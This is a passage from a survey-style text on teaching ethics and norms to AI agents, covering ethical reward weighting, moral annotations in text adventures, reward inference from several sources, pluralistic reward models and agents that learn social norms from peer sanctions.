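In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) object on similar grounds to learning ethics from human behaviour. They argue that an agent that learns by observing people can pick up their habits without becoming ethical. Some norms also need to hold without exception. For example, a robot sent to buy something must never steal it. They therefore have the designer write the ethical reward, and they calculate how heavily to weight it.

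In their method, a moral value consists of a list of norms and a score for how praiseworthy each action is. The agent loses 1 for each norm it violates and can gain up to 1 for a praiseworthy action. Its total reward is

R = task reward + w × ethical reward

The remaining problem is to find the smallest w that makes ethical conduct the best choice.

In the example game, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin. The agent earns 20 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step before that. The ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for using the bin.

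The method first computes every policy that would be best for some positive value of w. In this game there are three:

| Policy | Expected task return | Expected ethical return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws rubbish without regard to the other agent | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

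It then takes the two policies with the highest ethical returns and finds the weight at which their totals are equal. Solving 0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w gives w = 7, so any larger weight makes using the bin the best policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest a weight of 7.1. An agent trained with Q-learning in the resulting environment learned to use the bin in fewer than 1,500 attempts.

The table also shows that a tipping point like Pac-Man's can occur in other settings. Raising w from 5.3 to 6.9 has no effect on the best policy, but raising it to 7.1 changes the policy completely. Under a weighted sum, the agent's best policy stays the same until another policy has a higher total.

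The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The environment must be finite, and the designer must know it well enough to compute the candidate policies. The norms must not contradict one another, so the method excludes genuine moral dilemmas. At least one policy must obey every norm and earn the most praise possible. The agent must also learn the best policy, and it may break norms and incur penalties while learning.

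If these conditions hold, a sufficiently large weight w has the same effect as ranking the ethical objective strictly above the task. That weight remains sufficient only while the rewards stay the same, so the designer would have to recalculate it whenever they change, as with the delivery robot. The guarantee also covers only what the designer wrote down. In the rubbish game, the norm forbids hitting the other agent but permits leaving the rubbish on the street.

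### Text adventures with moral annotations

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues adapted 25 text adventures by Infocom, a game company of the 1980s. In these games, a player types commands such as "take watch" and reads what happens. The games contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every morally relevant event.

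Each annotation records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Killing a person scores 3, theft 2 and trespassing 1. The researchers intended the annotations only for measuring conduct, so an agent had to get its moral knowledge from another source.

The games' scores were a poor guide to moral behavior. One game gave the player 3 points for squeezing a lizard to death. Another deducted 10 points each for torturing a princess and searching through some leaves. The researchers followed expert routes through the games and found that 17.2% of rewarded actions were immoral.

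The points-seeking agent, CALM, used the language model GPT-2 to suggest commands and Q-learning to choose among them. To restrain it, Hendrycks and colleagues used a second language model trained to predict people's moral judgements of short scenarios. If this model's immorality score for a command exceeded a threshold, they subtracted 10 from the command's Q-value, which was usually enough to rule it out. They also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action. To see how much depended on the accuracy of the moral judgements, they repeated both methods with the annotations in place of the second model's scores.

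The immorality score is the total seriousness of an agent's bad acts toward others in one attempt, and completion is the share of the remaining points the agent earned.

| Agent | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Points only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, moral model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Q-value penalty, moral model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty, annotations | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Q-value penalty, annotations | 0.13 | 3.52% |
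| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

With the moral model, the Q-value penalty reduced immorality by 39% on average and lowered it in 22 of the 25 games. (The paper's text gives 64% and 23 games, which do not match its tables.) The penalty also reduced immoral actions throughout training. A Q-value penalty can stop the agent from trying an immoral action, whereas a reward penalty generally takes effect only after the agent has done something wrong.

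Knox and Stone had also found that a trainer's model worked better when it influenced the choice of action than when it changed the reward. The text-game comparison is weaker evidence for this than the table suggests, because the two penalties differed greatly in strength. Subtracting 10 from an action's Q-value effectively bans it, but an agent may still take an action with a reward penalty of 0.5 if the action is valuable enough. A larger reward penalty might have narrowed the gap.

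The moral model itself was a bigger limitation. It was only 63.4% accurate on a difficult set of moral questions, and in the games its input was just a short sentence made from the command, such as "I take watch." It therefore could not distinguish taking the player's own watch from taking a murdered employer's, an example the researchers give. A penalty applied after the action can account for the action's consequences, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

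They also tried a model that predicted how pleasant a situation would be. With this model, the agent's overall immorality score was higher, at 2.44, but its score for the most serious acts fell from 0.054 to 0.040. The choice of moral model affected which kinds of wrongdoing the agent avoided.

### When good conduct costs points

In the text games, restraint barely reduced average completion, which fell from 3.68% to 3.52% even with perfect moral information. Most of the wrongdoing that the penalty prevented was unnecessary. The unrestrained agent scored 0.85 for immorality per percentage point of completion, compared with 0.14 for the human experts, who took direct routes and few needless immoral actions.

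The experts still scored 14.12 by the time they finished, and many of their immoral actions earned points. An agent that completes less than 4% of a game encounters few chances to earn points this way. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than current language models, so an agent built today could probably get much further and would more often have to choose between points and good conduct. Some games also had large losses that are not visible in the averages. With perfect moral information, completion fell from 5.32% to 2.57% in *Zork I* and from 2.67% to 1.06% in *Plundered Hearts*, although it rose from 12.19% to 15.47% in *Zork III*.

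Restraint reduced agents' scores more where the forbidden act earned reward. The restrained Pac-Man policy earned 24% fewer points than the points-seeking one. In the rubbish game, expected task return fell by 87%, from 4.67 to 0.59. Most of this loss came from no longer hitting the other agent, and the rest from always using the bin. These percentages depend on the rewards and penalties the designers assigned to each act and delay, so they are not estimates of how much reward ethical conduct would sacrifice elsewhere.

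Sometimes an agent should not refuse a profitable act merely because it is bad in one respect. The text-game annotators marked an action as immoral if it had a bad aspect, even if something more important could justify it. Stealing medicine to save a life would therefore still count as theft. A player could reasonably steal it, but an agent with a fixed penalty of 10 would almost always leave the medicine.

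## Inferring one reward from teachers who disagree

The text-game agent would leave the medicine because its designers treated the verdict on theft as final. A designer can instead treat such a verdict as evidence about a reward that the learner cannot observe. The learner then revises its estimate of that reward as it gets more evidence from ratings, demonstrations, corrections or game points.

### Signals as clues to a hidden reward

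Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* how a robot can interpret very different signals this way. They model each signal as a choice among options, even when nobody has listed the options. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot can infer that stopping was probably better than what it was about to do. Praise similarly suggests that the robot did better than the person expected.

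People do not always choose the best option, so the model makes better options more likely without making them certain:

P(choice | r) = exp(β × r(choice)) / sum of exp(β × r(option)) over all options

In this formula, r is one candidate for the hidden reward, and r(option) is the reward it gives to the robot behaviour the option represents. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when it is very high, the person almost never makes a mistake. The learner calculates this probability for every candidate reward and updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule.

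Suppose the delivery robot starts with two equally likely candidate reward functions: either the garden matters and the road is worth 2 more than the shortcut, or the garden doesn't matter and the shortcut is worth 1 more than the road. With β at 1, a resident who compares the routes will choose the road 88% of the time if the garden matters and 27% of the time if it doesn't. When the resident chooses the road, the probability that the garden matters rises from 50% to 77%. If the resident later switches the robot off at the garden gate, and the same differences in value apply, that probability rises to 91%. The comparison and the emergency stop both update the same estimate, without anyone having to decide how many points a stop is worth.

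The learner can also use an environmental reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, because the designer has usually checked that it produces good behaviour in the training environment. A peer signal is harder to include, because the learner would need a model of what the peer wants and how that relates to the hidden reward.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use neural networks to apply the approach to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. They give each type of feedback its own probability formula and multiply the probabilities. In the formula for stops, for example, a person becomes more likely to intervene as the agent's mistakes accumulate. They report that learning from several types together worked better than learning from one, and that the designer no longer has to balance the types by hand. The assumptions about reliability still affect the balance, because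 a higher β for demonstrations makes each demonstration count for more.

### Confidence in a value that neither source supports

Multiplying probabilities works when the formulas describe people correctly. Suppose that two sources estimate how much a garden is worth, and that each estimate is a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One is centred on 1 and the other on 5. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, so each has a precision of 4. Multiplying the curves adds the precisions and averages the centres:

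- combined centre = (4 × 1 + 4 × 5) / 8 = 3
- combined standard deviation = √(1/8) ≈ 0.35

The learner is now more confident than either source was, but in a value that both sources rated very unlikely. It would have reached exactly the same result if both sources had agreed on 3. If the assumptions were right, the estimates would differ by more than about 1.4 only 5% of the time, so a gap of 4 is strong evidence of misspecification, a mismatch between how a source produces its signal and how the learner assumes it does. Multiplication leaves out this evidence because it treats the assumptions as true.

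Such mismatches can arise in everyday choices. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, fuller packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, the median loss from errors about the available options was zero, because the robot often behaved the same way despite them. But some errors led it to believe the opposite of what the person wanted.

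Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examined how accurate a model of human behaviour needs to be to infer reward. They proved that a tiny error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward, but their proof uses a person whose behaviour deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the human model. Their experiments with simulated biases and real human demonstrations supported this more optimistic result. Better models of people should therefore usually improve reward inference, although the smoothness condition fails even in some simple navigation problems.

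### Four requirements for a combined reward

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, look for a way to combine rewards when at least one model of the person is wrong. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. Her words suggest that she prefers toast, while her choices suggest that she prefers cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to temptation. Until the learner knows which explanation is right, it should become less certain about what she prefers.

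They describe a reward as a list of weights, one for each feature of a situation, such as the number of cakes. A method for combining two lists should return a range of possible true rewards with a probability for each. An agent could then act on what it knows, ask about the rest and avoid destroying options it may need later. For this purpose they propose four desiderata:

- Mix-and-match support: each source may be wrong about different features, so the range should include every list that takes each weight from one source or the other.
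- Intermediate trade-offs: if the sources disagree about how much one feature matters relative to another, the range should include the ratios in between.
- Informativeness: if both sources lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the range should lead to it too.
- Balance: the behaviour that each source recommends should appear about equally often.

For example, Alice can book a 9-hour flight for $1, a 5-hour flight for $2, a 2-hour flight for $6 or a 1-hour flight for $9. She has asked for the shortest flight, but her past bookings suggest that she cares mostly about price. The $2 flight is best if she values an hour at $1, and the $6 flight is best if she values it at $2. An assistant that considered only the cheapest and shortest flights would never ask her about these two.

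### Mixing behaviour instead of weights

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines what agents would do under the two rewards:

1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1 at random.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, or sequences of states and actions. Each comes from an agent pursuing one source's reward with probability b, and otherwise from an agent pursuing the other's.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that would explain the whole set.
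4. Repeat these steps to build up a range of rewards.

For Alice, one simulated set might contain three trajectories that end in toast and seven that end in cake. The inferred reward would then lead a slightly random agent to make toast about 30% of the time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that, under the same model of slightly random choice, pursuing any reward in the range produces average results between those of the two sources. The agent's expected true return therefore can't be lower than it would be under the worse source. This protection is limited because two sources that share a mistake will both lead to the same bad behaviour.

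A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", simulates agents for all the mix-and-match rewards. The researchers compared both versions with five simpler methods:

| Method | How it combines the sources | Mix-and-match support | Intermediate trade-offs | Informativeness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Adds the lists of weights | No | No | Medium | No |
| Gaussian | Centres a bell curve on their average | Yes | Yes | None | No |
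| Averages of the inputs | Includes every weighted average of the two lists | No | No | Medium | Roughly |
| Averages of mixed lists | Includes every weighted average of the mix-and-match lists | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
| Uniform points | Gives each mix-and-match list equal probability | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
| MIRD | Mixes behaviour from the two sources | No | No | Strong | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Mixes behaviour from all the mix-and-match lists | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

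Strong informativeness preserves agreement on a single feature, such as always using soap to wash dishes, even if the sources disagree about everything else. Medium informativeness preserves agreement only when the sources lead to identical behaviour overall. Weak informativeness preserves it only when every reward made by mixing and matching parts of the sources' rewards also leads to that behaviour.

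### Flour, dough and pasta

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen. An agent can turn flour into dough and then make cake or avocado toast, or it can use the flour directly for pasta. It cannot reverse any of these steps. The planning program discouraged actions that would reduce the agent's ability to pursue other rewards in the range.

In one test, one source gave toast a weight of 1 and the other gave cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7. The agent should make dough, which both dishes need, and then stop. With the additive method, it always made toast because toast had the larger weight. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to let the preference for toast override the preference for cake, but they sometimes left the agent doing nothing because the inferred rewards had penalised dough.

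The scale of the rewards affects a method that mixes behaviour less than it affected the delivery robot's weighted sum, because doubling the company's rewards barely changes what an agent serving only the company would do.

In another test, both sources favoured cake, with weights of 1 and 0.1. Every method led to baking it except the Gaussian one, whose estimate had a centre of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, giving a probability of about 22% that cake was bad. The Gaussian's spread depends only on settings the designer chose in advance, so it can be too narrow when sources conflict and too wide when they agree.

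A third test exposed a conflict between the desiderata themselves. The sources gave these weights:

| Source | Cake | Toast | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Neither source would choose pasta. But if A is wrong about cake and B is wrong about toast, the true weights are 0, 0 and 1, and pasta is best. The agent using MIRD-IF allowed for this possibility and kept the flour, while the agent using MIRD made dough, which ruled out pasta.

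Krasheninnikov and colleagues count keeping the flour as a success if the agent should guard against independent errors, and as a failure if it should act on what the sources jointly imply. The better standard depends on which errors are likely and how much harm a delay would do. A robot that preserves every option might delay a patient's medicine while it asks about something less urgent, such as flowerbeds. The researchers recommend MIRD when the agent has to act and MIRD-IF when robustness matters more.

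The evidence for either is still slight. The kitchen was tiny, its rules were known, and the researchers wrote most of the rewards by hand. MIRD also has to solve a full inverse reinforcement learning problem for each reward in the range, which could take too much computation in a realistic environment. The tests did not include an agent that asked questions, although the argument for keeping options open depends on the agent being able to ask them.

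### Which evidence to collect next

More data of the same kind may not resolve the uncertainty, because even unlimited, accurate data can fit several rewards equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) explain this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They also prove that combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than using either alone if the sources are incomparable, meaning that each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot.

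Suppose the reward must be A, B or C. Demonstrations can show whether it is C but cannot distinguish A from B, while ratings can show whether it is A but cannot distinguish B from C. Together they identify the reward exactly. If ratings could distinguish all three, demonstrations would add no further information about the reward.

Skalse and colleagues found that most sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, so a designer might gain more by observing people in several environments. Their theorem assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it. It therefore supports combining incomplete sources, but does not help when one is misleading.

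How much a learner can infer about the reward also depends on the form of feedback. A demonstration shows that one route is at least as good as every other route from the same starting point, whereas a comparison can involve any two routes. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the full set of comparisons therefore leaves less ambiguity than demonstrations or corrections. A single comparison can still reveal less than a single demonstration, because it rules out only one alternative.

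Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a less reliable teacher can be more informative than a more reliable one. A perfectly reliable teacher will choose the road every time, whether it is worth 1 more than the shortcut or only 0.2 more. A teacher with a β of 1 will choose it 73% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second, so the robot can estimate the size of the difference from how often the teacher makes mistakes. It needs this estimate to weigh the garden against a late delivery.

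Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers, with β ranging from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. Before each question, the algorithm calculated which teacher's answer would improve its estimate most on average. Over 100 questions, it learned the weights of these features more accurately than when it always asked the most reliable teacher or chose teachers at random. It tended to ask reliable teachers first, to find out which option was better, and less reliable ones later, to find out how much better it was.

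The algorithm was given every teacher's β, which a real system would have to estimate. The method also depends on teachers confusing similar options more often than very different ones. A prejudiced or misinformed teacher's mistakes will not follow this pattern.

### When there is no single reward to find

These methods all assume that the teachers are reporting on the same reward. Suppose that 70 of 100 residents always prefer the road and 30 always prefer the shortcut. A learner that assumes one shared reward and a β of 1 will conclude that the road is worth about 0.85 more than the shortcut and that the minority made mistakes. But the residents made no mistakes, and none of them has the mild preference the learner inferred.

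Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a separate reward model for each person. Participants watched examples of an agent's behaviour and explained what they thought of it. A language model, GPT-3.5, then suggested which features they seemed to care about and which others they might consider, and they replied. It also asked about the example it was least certain about. A language model then judged new behaviour on each person's behalf, using their full conversation as instructions.

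In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent collecting apples among neighbouring orchards was behaving respectfully. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every choice might harm someone. All participants came from the University of Waterloo. Each labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers tested the models on 20 of them.

The personal reward models matched their owners' judgements of respect 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective conversation. (These figures weight respectful and disrespectful cases equally.) In the driving study, the figures were 65% and 53%, but with only nine participants the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The conversation may have changed people's views as well as revealed them, because they labelled the scenarios afterwards and several said their idea of respect had developed.

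Comparing small neural networks trained on different people's data provides better evidence that people held different standards. In the orchard study, networks trained on 30 examples from one person reached 59% accuracy on average. A network trained on everyone's examples had 21 times as much data but reached only 48%, which is no better than guessing. Pooling should have helped if people had shared a standard but applied it carelessly. The participants' explanations also differed. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features.

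The driving study gave a different result. People agreed more about driving than about respect, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Networks that used a list of each scenario's features reached 79% accuracy when trained individually and 77% when trained together. For networks that used images, pooling raised accuracy from 67% to 77%. Separate models therefore seem most useful where people differ, and less useful where they largely agree and the learning problem is hard. In both studies, Blair and colleagues measured how well the models predicted people's judgements, but did not test how an agent trained on those models would behave.

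### One policy for people who disagree

A personal assistant can follow its owner's reward model, but the delivery robot has to take one route past everyone's houses. Blair and colleagues suggest learning the individual rewards first and then combining them using methods from social choice, the study of how groups make collective decisions. This makes the compromise visible, unlike pooling everyone's feedback in one reward model.

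Suppose that three residents' models score the routes as follows:

| Route | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Road | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 | 5 |

A robot that maximises the total or follows the majority takes the shortcut, while one that gives priority to the worst-off resident takes the road.

Addition is easier to defend here than in the kitchen example. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which suggests that maximising a fixed weighted sum of people's utilities leads to outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. The theorem assumes that each person's utility function is correct, so a designer would still have to deal with errors in each function before adding them up.

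The designer would also need scores that mean the same thing for different people. Blair and colleagues' models return only yes-or-no verdicts, so adding up the verdicts amounts to counting votes, much as some researchers do with moral theories. A resident who would lose a prized flowerbed then has no more influence than one who slightly prefers a quiet path.

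## Agents that learn norms from public punishment

Many groups have rules that nobody voted on. Members punish conduct they dislike, and newcomers learn what is allowed by seeing who gets punished. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn norms this way. A sanction is a reward or punishment that one agent gives another in response to its conduct. The sanctions are public, so every agent receives a record of all of them, as if through gossip or a shared database. The agents share nothing else, so none can see another's rewards or policy. One motivating example is traffic, where cars from competing companies may keep their software private but can still honk at one another and at human drivers.

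### Predicting what the group will punish

In the researchers' games, an agent punishes another by zapping it with a short-range beam. Whenever an agent has another in range, its choice is recorded as disapproval (z = 1) if it zaps and approval (z = 0) if it does anything else. The record also includes c, the image the agent saw just before it chose.

Each agent trains a classifier on these records. The classifier, Ψ (psi), is a neural network that takes an image and predicts the probability that an agent in that situation would zap. Training reduces this loss, where M is the number of opportunities to punish:

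L = −(1/M) × sum of [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

The loss is low when the classifier gave a high probability to what happened. If it predicted a zap with probability 0.8, that prediction adds about 0.22 to the total loss when the agent zaps and 1.61 when it doesn't.

Each agent also receives a pseudoreward, an internal bonus or penalty on top of its points from the game:

- +α if it zaps and its classifier predicts a zap (Ψ of at least 0.5)
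- −β if it zaps and its classifier does not predict one
- 0 if it does not zap

Vinitsky and colleagues call this design the Classifier Norm Model. They set α and β at 0.2 and 0.4 in one game and at 1 and 2 in the other, so an agent lost twice as much by punishing against the group's pattern as it gained by punishing in line with it.

The records measure disapproval only roughly. Agents also zap each other to reach food first, and the classifier learns from these zaps as though they expressed a norm. An agent that is busy eating counts as approving of everyone in range.

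### Why agents comply

The pseudoreward applies only to punishing, so an agent's incentive to obey a norm has to come from the game itself. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps, during which it can't eat. A second zap within about 50 steps deducts 10 points and removes the agent from the game for another 25 steps. Food is worth only 1 or 2 points, so an agent that maximises its total reward learns to avoid whatever tends to get it zapped.

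This works only if agents can recognise the conduct that others punish. In both games, an agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and tends to turn grey after eating. A grey agent is therefore usually a free rider, benefiting from the others' work without contributing. If the group zaps grey agents more often than blue ones, an agent can reduce its risk of being zapped by planting blue berries.

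Peers therefore influence each agent in two ways. They lower its reward when they zap it, and the records of their zaps determine which agents it will earn a bonus for zapping.

### Planting berries and cleaning up pollution

In the berry game, 16 agents share 384 patches that grow red, green or blue berries. A patch produces berries faster when more patches have the same colour. If the colours are evenly split, total growth is proportional to 3 × 128² = 49,152. If every patch has the same colour, it is proportional to 384² = 147,456, three times as much. Agents can replant patches, but they can't eat while they plant. They need to settle on one colour, and enough of them have to do the replanting.

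In the cleaning game, apples grow faster when one of two kinds of pollution outweighs the other. Agents gain nothing by cleaning both kinds equally, so they too have to settle on one kind to clean and share the work.

The researchers compared agents using the Classifier Norm Model with agents that used the same learning algorithm without its influence:

| | Berry game | Cleaning game |
|---|---|---|
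| Number of runs | 20 | 10 |
| Coordination | The commonest colour covered more than half the patches on average | One kind of pollution dominated more clearly |
| Collective return | Higher | Higher |
| Number of zaps | No visible change | Higher |

Collective return is the total reward of all the agents, including the penalty for getting zapped. It leaves out the pseudoreward for punishing, so that bonus did not inflate the result. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the gain came from a change in how agents used their zaps, not from a drop in zapping. Agents with the model had more to lose by abandoning the dominant colour.

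### How a group settles on blue berries

In the berry game, half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. No agent prefers blue, yet some groups planted mostly blue berries.

The researchers explain this as a bandwagon effect. Early in training, agents act almost at random, so they may by chance zap grey agents slightly more often than blue ones. The researchers trained the classifier with equal total weight on zaps and non-zaps, although zaps were much rarer. The classifier therefore predicts a zap whenever an observation is more common among zaps than among non-zaps.

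Suppose agents meet equal numbers of grey and blue neighbours, and zap 3% of the grey ones and 2% of the blue ones. A classifier given only colour would score grey at about 0.55 and blue at about 0.44. Every agent would then earn 0.2 for zapping a grey neighbour and lose 0.4 for zapping a blue one. A difference of one percentage point, which may have arisen by chance, would now determine which zaps are rewarded. Agents would zap grey neighbours more often and blue ones less, widening the gap in the next records and making it safest to plant blue.

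Each berry is worth 1 point to everyone if every patch is blue, but if every patch were red, a berry would be worth 2 points to half the agents and still 1 to the rest. Switching from blue to red would therefore make half the group better off and nobody worse off, once the replanting was done. But an agent that starts planting red on its own loses time it could spend eating, barely affects how fast red berries grow, and is more likely to get zapped.

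Agreeing on blue is still better than not agreeing at all. With an even split of colours, agents that ate whatever grew would average about 1.33 points per berry but have only a third as many berries. A norm can therefore raise the group's reward and still be worse for the group than other available norms. The agents' classifiers could be highly accurate in such a group, because they predict what the group punishes, not what would benefit it.

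Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games, agents built to their design might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for social scientists who want to model real societies, where many norms are bad. It also gives robot designers a reason to check which norm a robot has learned.

### A classifier that has to stop learning

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers changed them one at a time in the cleaning game, with ten runs for each change.

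Normally they froze each agent's classifier after 50 million steps. (The paper's main text gives the same figure for the berry game, but its appendix gives 100 million.) When they let the classifier continue learning, collective return rose sharply early on and then quickly decayed. They were unsure why, but suggest two explanations. Agents may have zapped cooperative neighbours by accident often enough for the classifier to learn that cooperation deserves punishment. Alternatively, the norm may have eroded because it worked. Once agents stopped free riding, the classifier would have received no new examples of free riding being punished, so it could have stopped classifying free riding as wrong, allowing the behaviour to return.

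In another test, agents learned only from sanctions they had observed directly. They did better than agents without the model, but worse than agents with access to every sanction. An agent that sees only its own neighbourhood has fewer examples, so it probably learns a less reliable version of the norm. Setting both the bonus and the penalty to 0.9 reduced the return slightly. An apple is worth 1 point, so an agent could now profit by zapping a well-behaved rival if this won it an extra apple.

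Freezing the classifier keeps the norm stable but makes it hard to correct. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises this problem for robots trained on text such as old children's stories, warning that a robot unable to discard outdated norms quickly may perpetuate them. If the garden on the delivery route became a public path, robots with frozen classifiers would still earn a bonus for zapping any robot that used it.

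### Practice on a harmless berry

Agents can learn to obey a norm from punishment only if someone is good at punishing violations. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied this skill in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, using norms they chose themselves. Eight agents at a time collected berries worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent got only 1 point for each further berry.

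An agent that fired a zap lost 20 points, and its target lost 35. But an agent that ate a taboo berry appeared to the others in a different colour, and any agent that zapped it gained 15 points. The researchers compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with a taboo on both that berry and a harmless one. They call the taboo on the harmless berry a "silly rule".

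Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison, because they had eaten many other berries by the time it took effect. The taboo helped because breaking it brought a penalty much sooner. The environmental reward also contained the information in this peer signal, but it came too late for the agents to use.

Agents with both taboos avoided the poison better than agents with only the useful one. For part of the training they also earned more in total, even though they spent effort punishing a harmless act. The groups with two taboos had a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten training periods, although the sixth-period result was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

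Köster and colleagues attribute the advantage to practice. Chasing and zapping an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so a second taboo gives agents more chances to learn it. Compliance depends on this skill because eating the harmless taboo berry earns 4 points but risks losing 35, which lowers an agent's expected score once the chance of being zapped exceeds 4/35, or about 11%. Among agents that can't yet aim, breaking a taboo may still be worth the risk.

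Populations that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was strong with one taboo (−0.79) but weaker and not statistically significant with two (−0.39). Extra practice may also make good enforcement more stable. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the study by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into zapping innocent agents, but none with both taboos did.

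This doesn't show that arbitrary norms are generally good for a group. The harmless berry was one of 24 colours, so agents lost little by avoiding it, and they would lose more from a pointless ban on something valuable. The researchers also supplied the taboos and the reward for enforcing them, whereas agents using the Classifier Norm Model had to infer the norm from one another's zaps.

### Inferring norms from what agents avoid

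In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that learn norms without punishment. Each agent assumes that the others follow a shared set of rules while pursuing their own interests. It starts with a list of 68 possible rules, such as a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory or a duty to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. It then uses the other agents' actions to update its belief in each rule separately by Bayes' rule.

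The best evidence of a rule is an agent passing up something profitable. Suppose a new delivery robot assigns a 5% probability to a rule against crossing the garden. It estimates that other robots would take the road 20% of the time without the rule and 90% of the time with it. Each robot it sees take the road multiplies the odds of the rule by 4.5. After four, the probability is about 96%, even though the new robot has not seen any robot cross the garden or be punished for it.

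In the main experiment, a Bayesian learner joined three experienced agents who followed five rules. After 300 steps it had identified 83% of the rules on average, while methods that learn norms by trial and error from sanctions can take millions of steps. The comparison favors the Bayesian learner, because it started with a list of candidate rules and a model of how the environment works.

Only 32% of the rules the learner accepted were ones the other agents actually followed. In some runs it concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55% dirty, a level the river never reached because agents kept cleaning it. It also doubted a real rule, that a farmer must pay a cleaner in apples. Its average confidence in this rule was only 0.4 because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed. Punishment could help with both errors, since a group would be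 unlikely to punish agents for breaking a rule it did not have, and might punish a farmer who never paid.

Sanctions can supply both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to follow it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan separated the two by giving their agents a built-in aversion to violating any rule they believed in, so the agents needed evidence of norms but no sanctions to motivate them. In one experiment, three agents started with no established rules, and each tried out possible rules and treated the others' behaviour as evidence. Even without punishment, they converged on a shared set of rules, many of which served no purpose.

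### Language models as newcomers

An agent that could learn from other agents' punishments would not have to break every rule itself to learn it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether current language models can do this in *NormGym*. A model controls a newcomer in a simulated place, such as a café, and has to complete two goals among five to nine other agents. The community follows one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to leave by or how a queue should bend. When any agent breaks the norm, a red X appears on that agent for one step.

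The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. The researchers then test it in new situations, without further learning, and count a success only if it completes both goals without a violation.

| Newcomer | Success rate in a familiar layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Reinforcement learning agent (better of two versions) | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
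| People (best result for each of 25 norms) | 88.0% |

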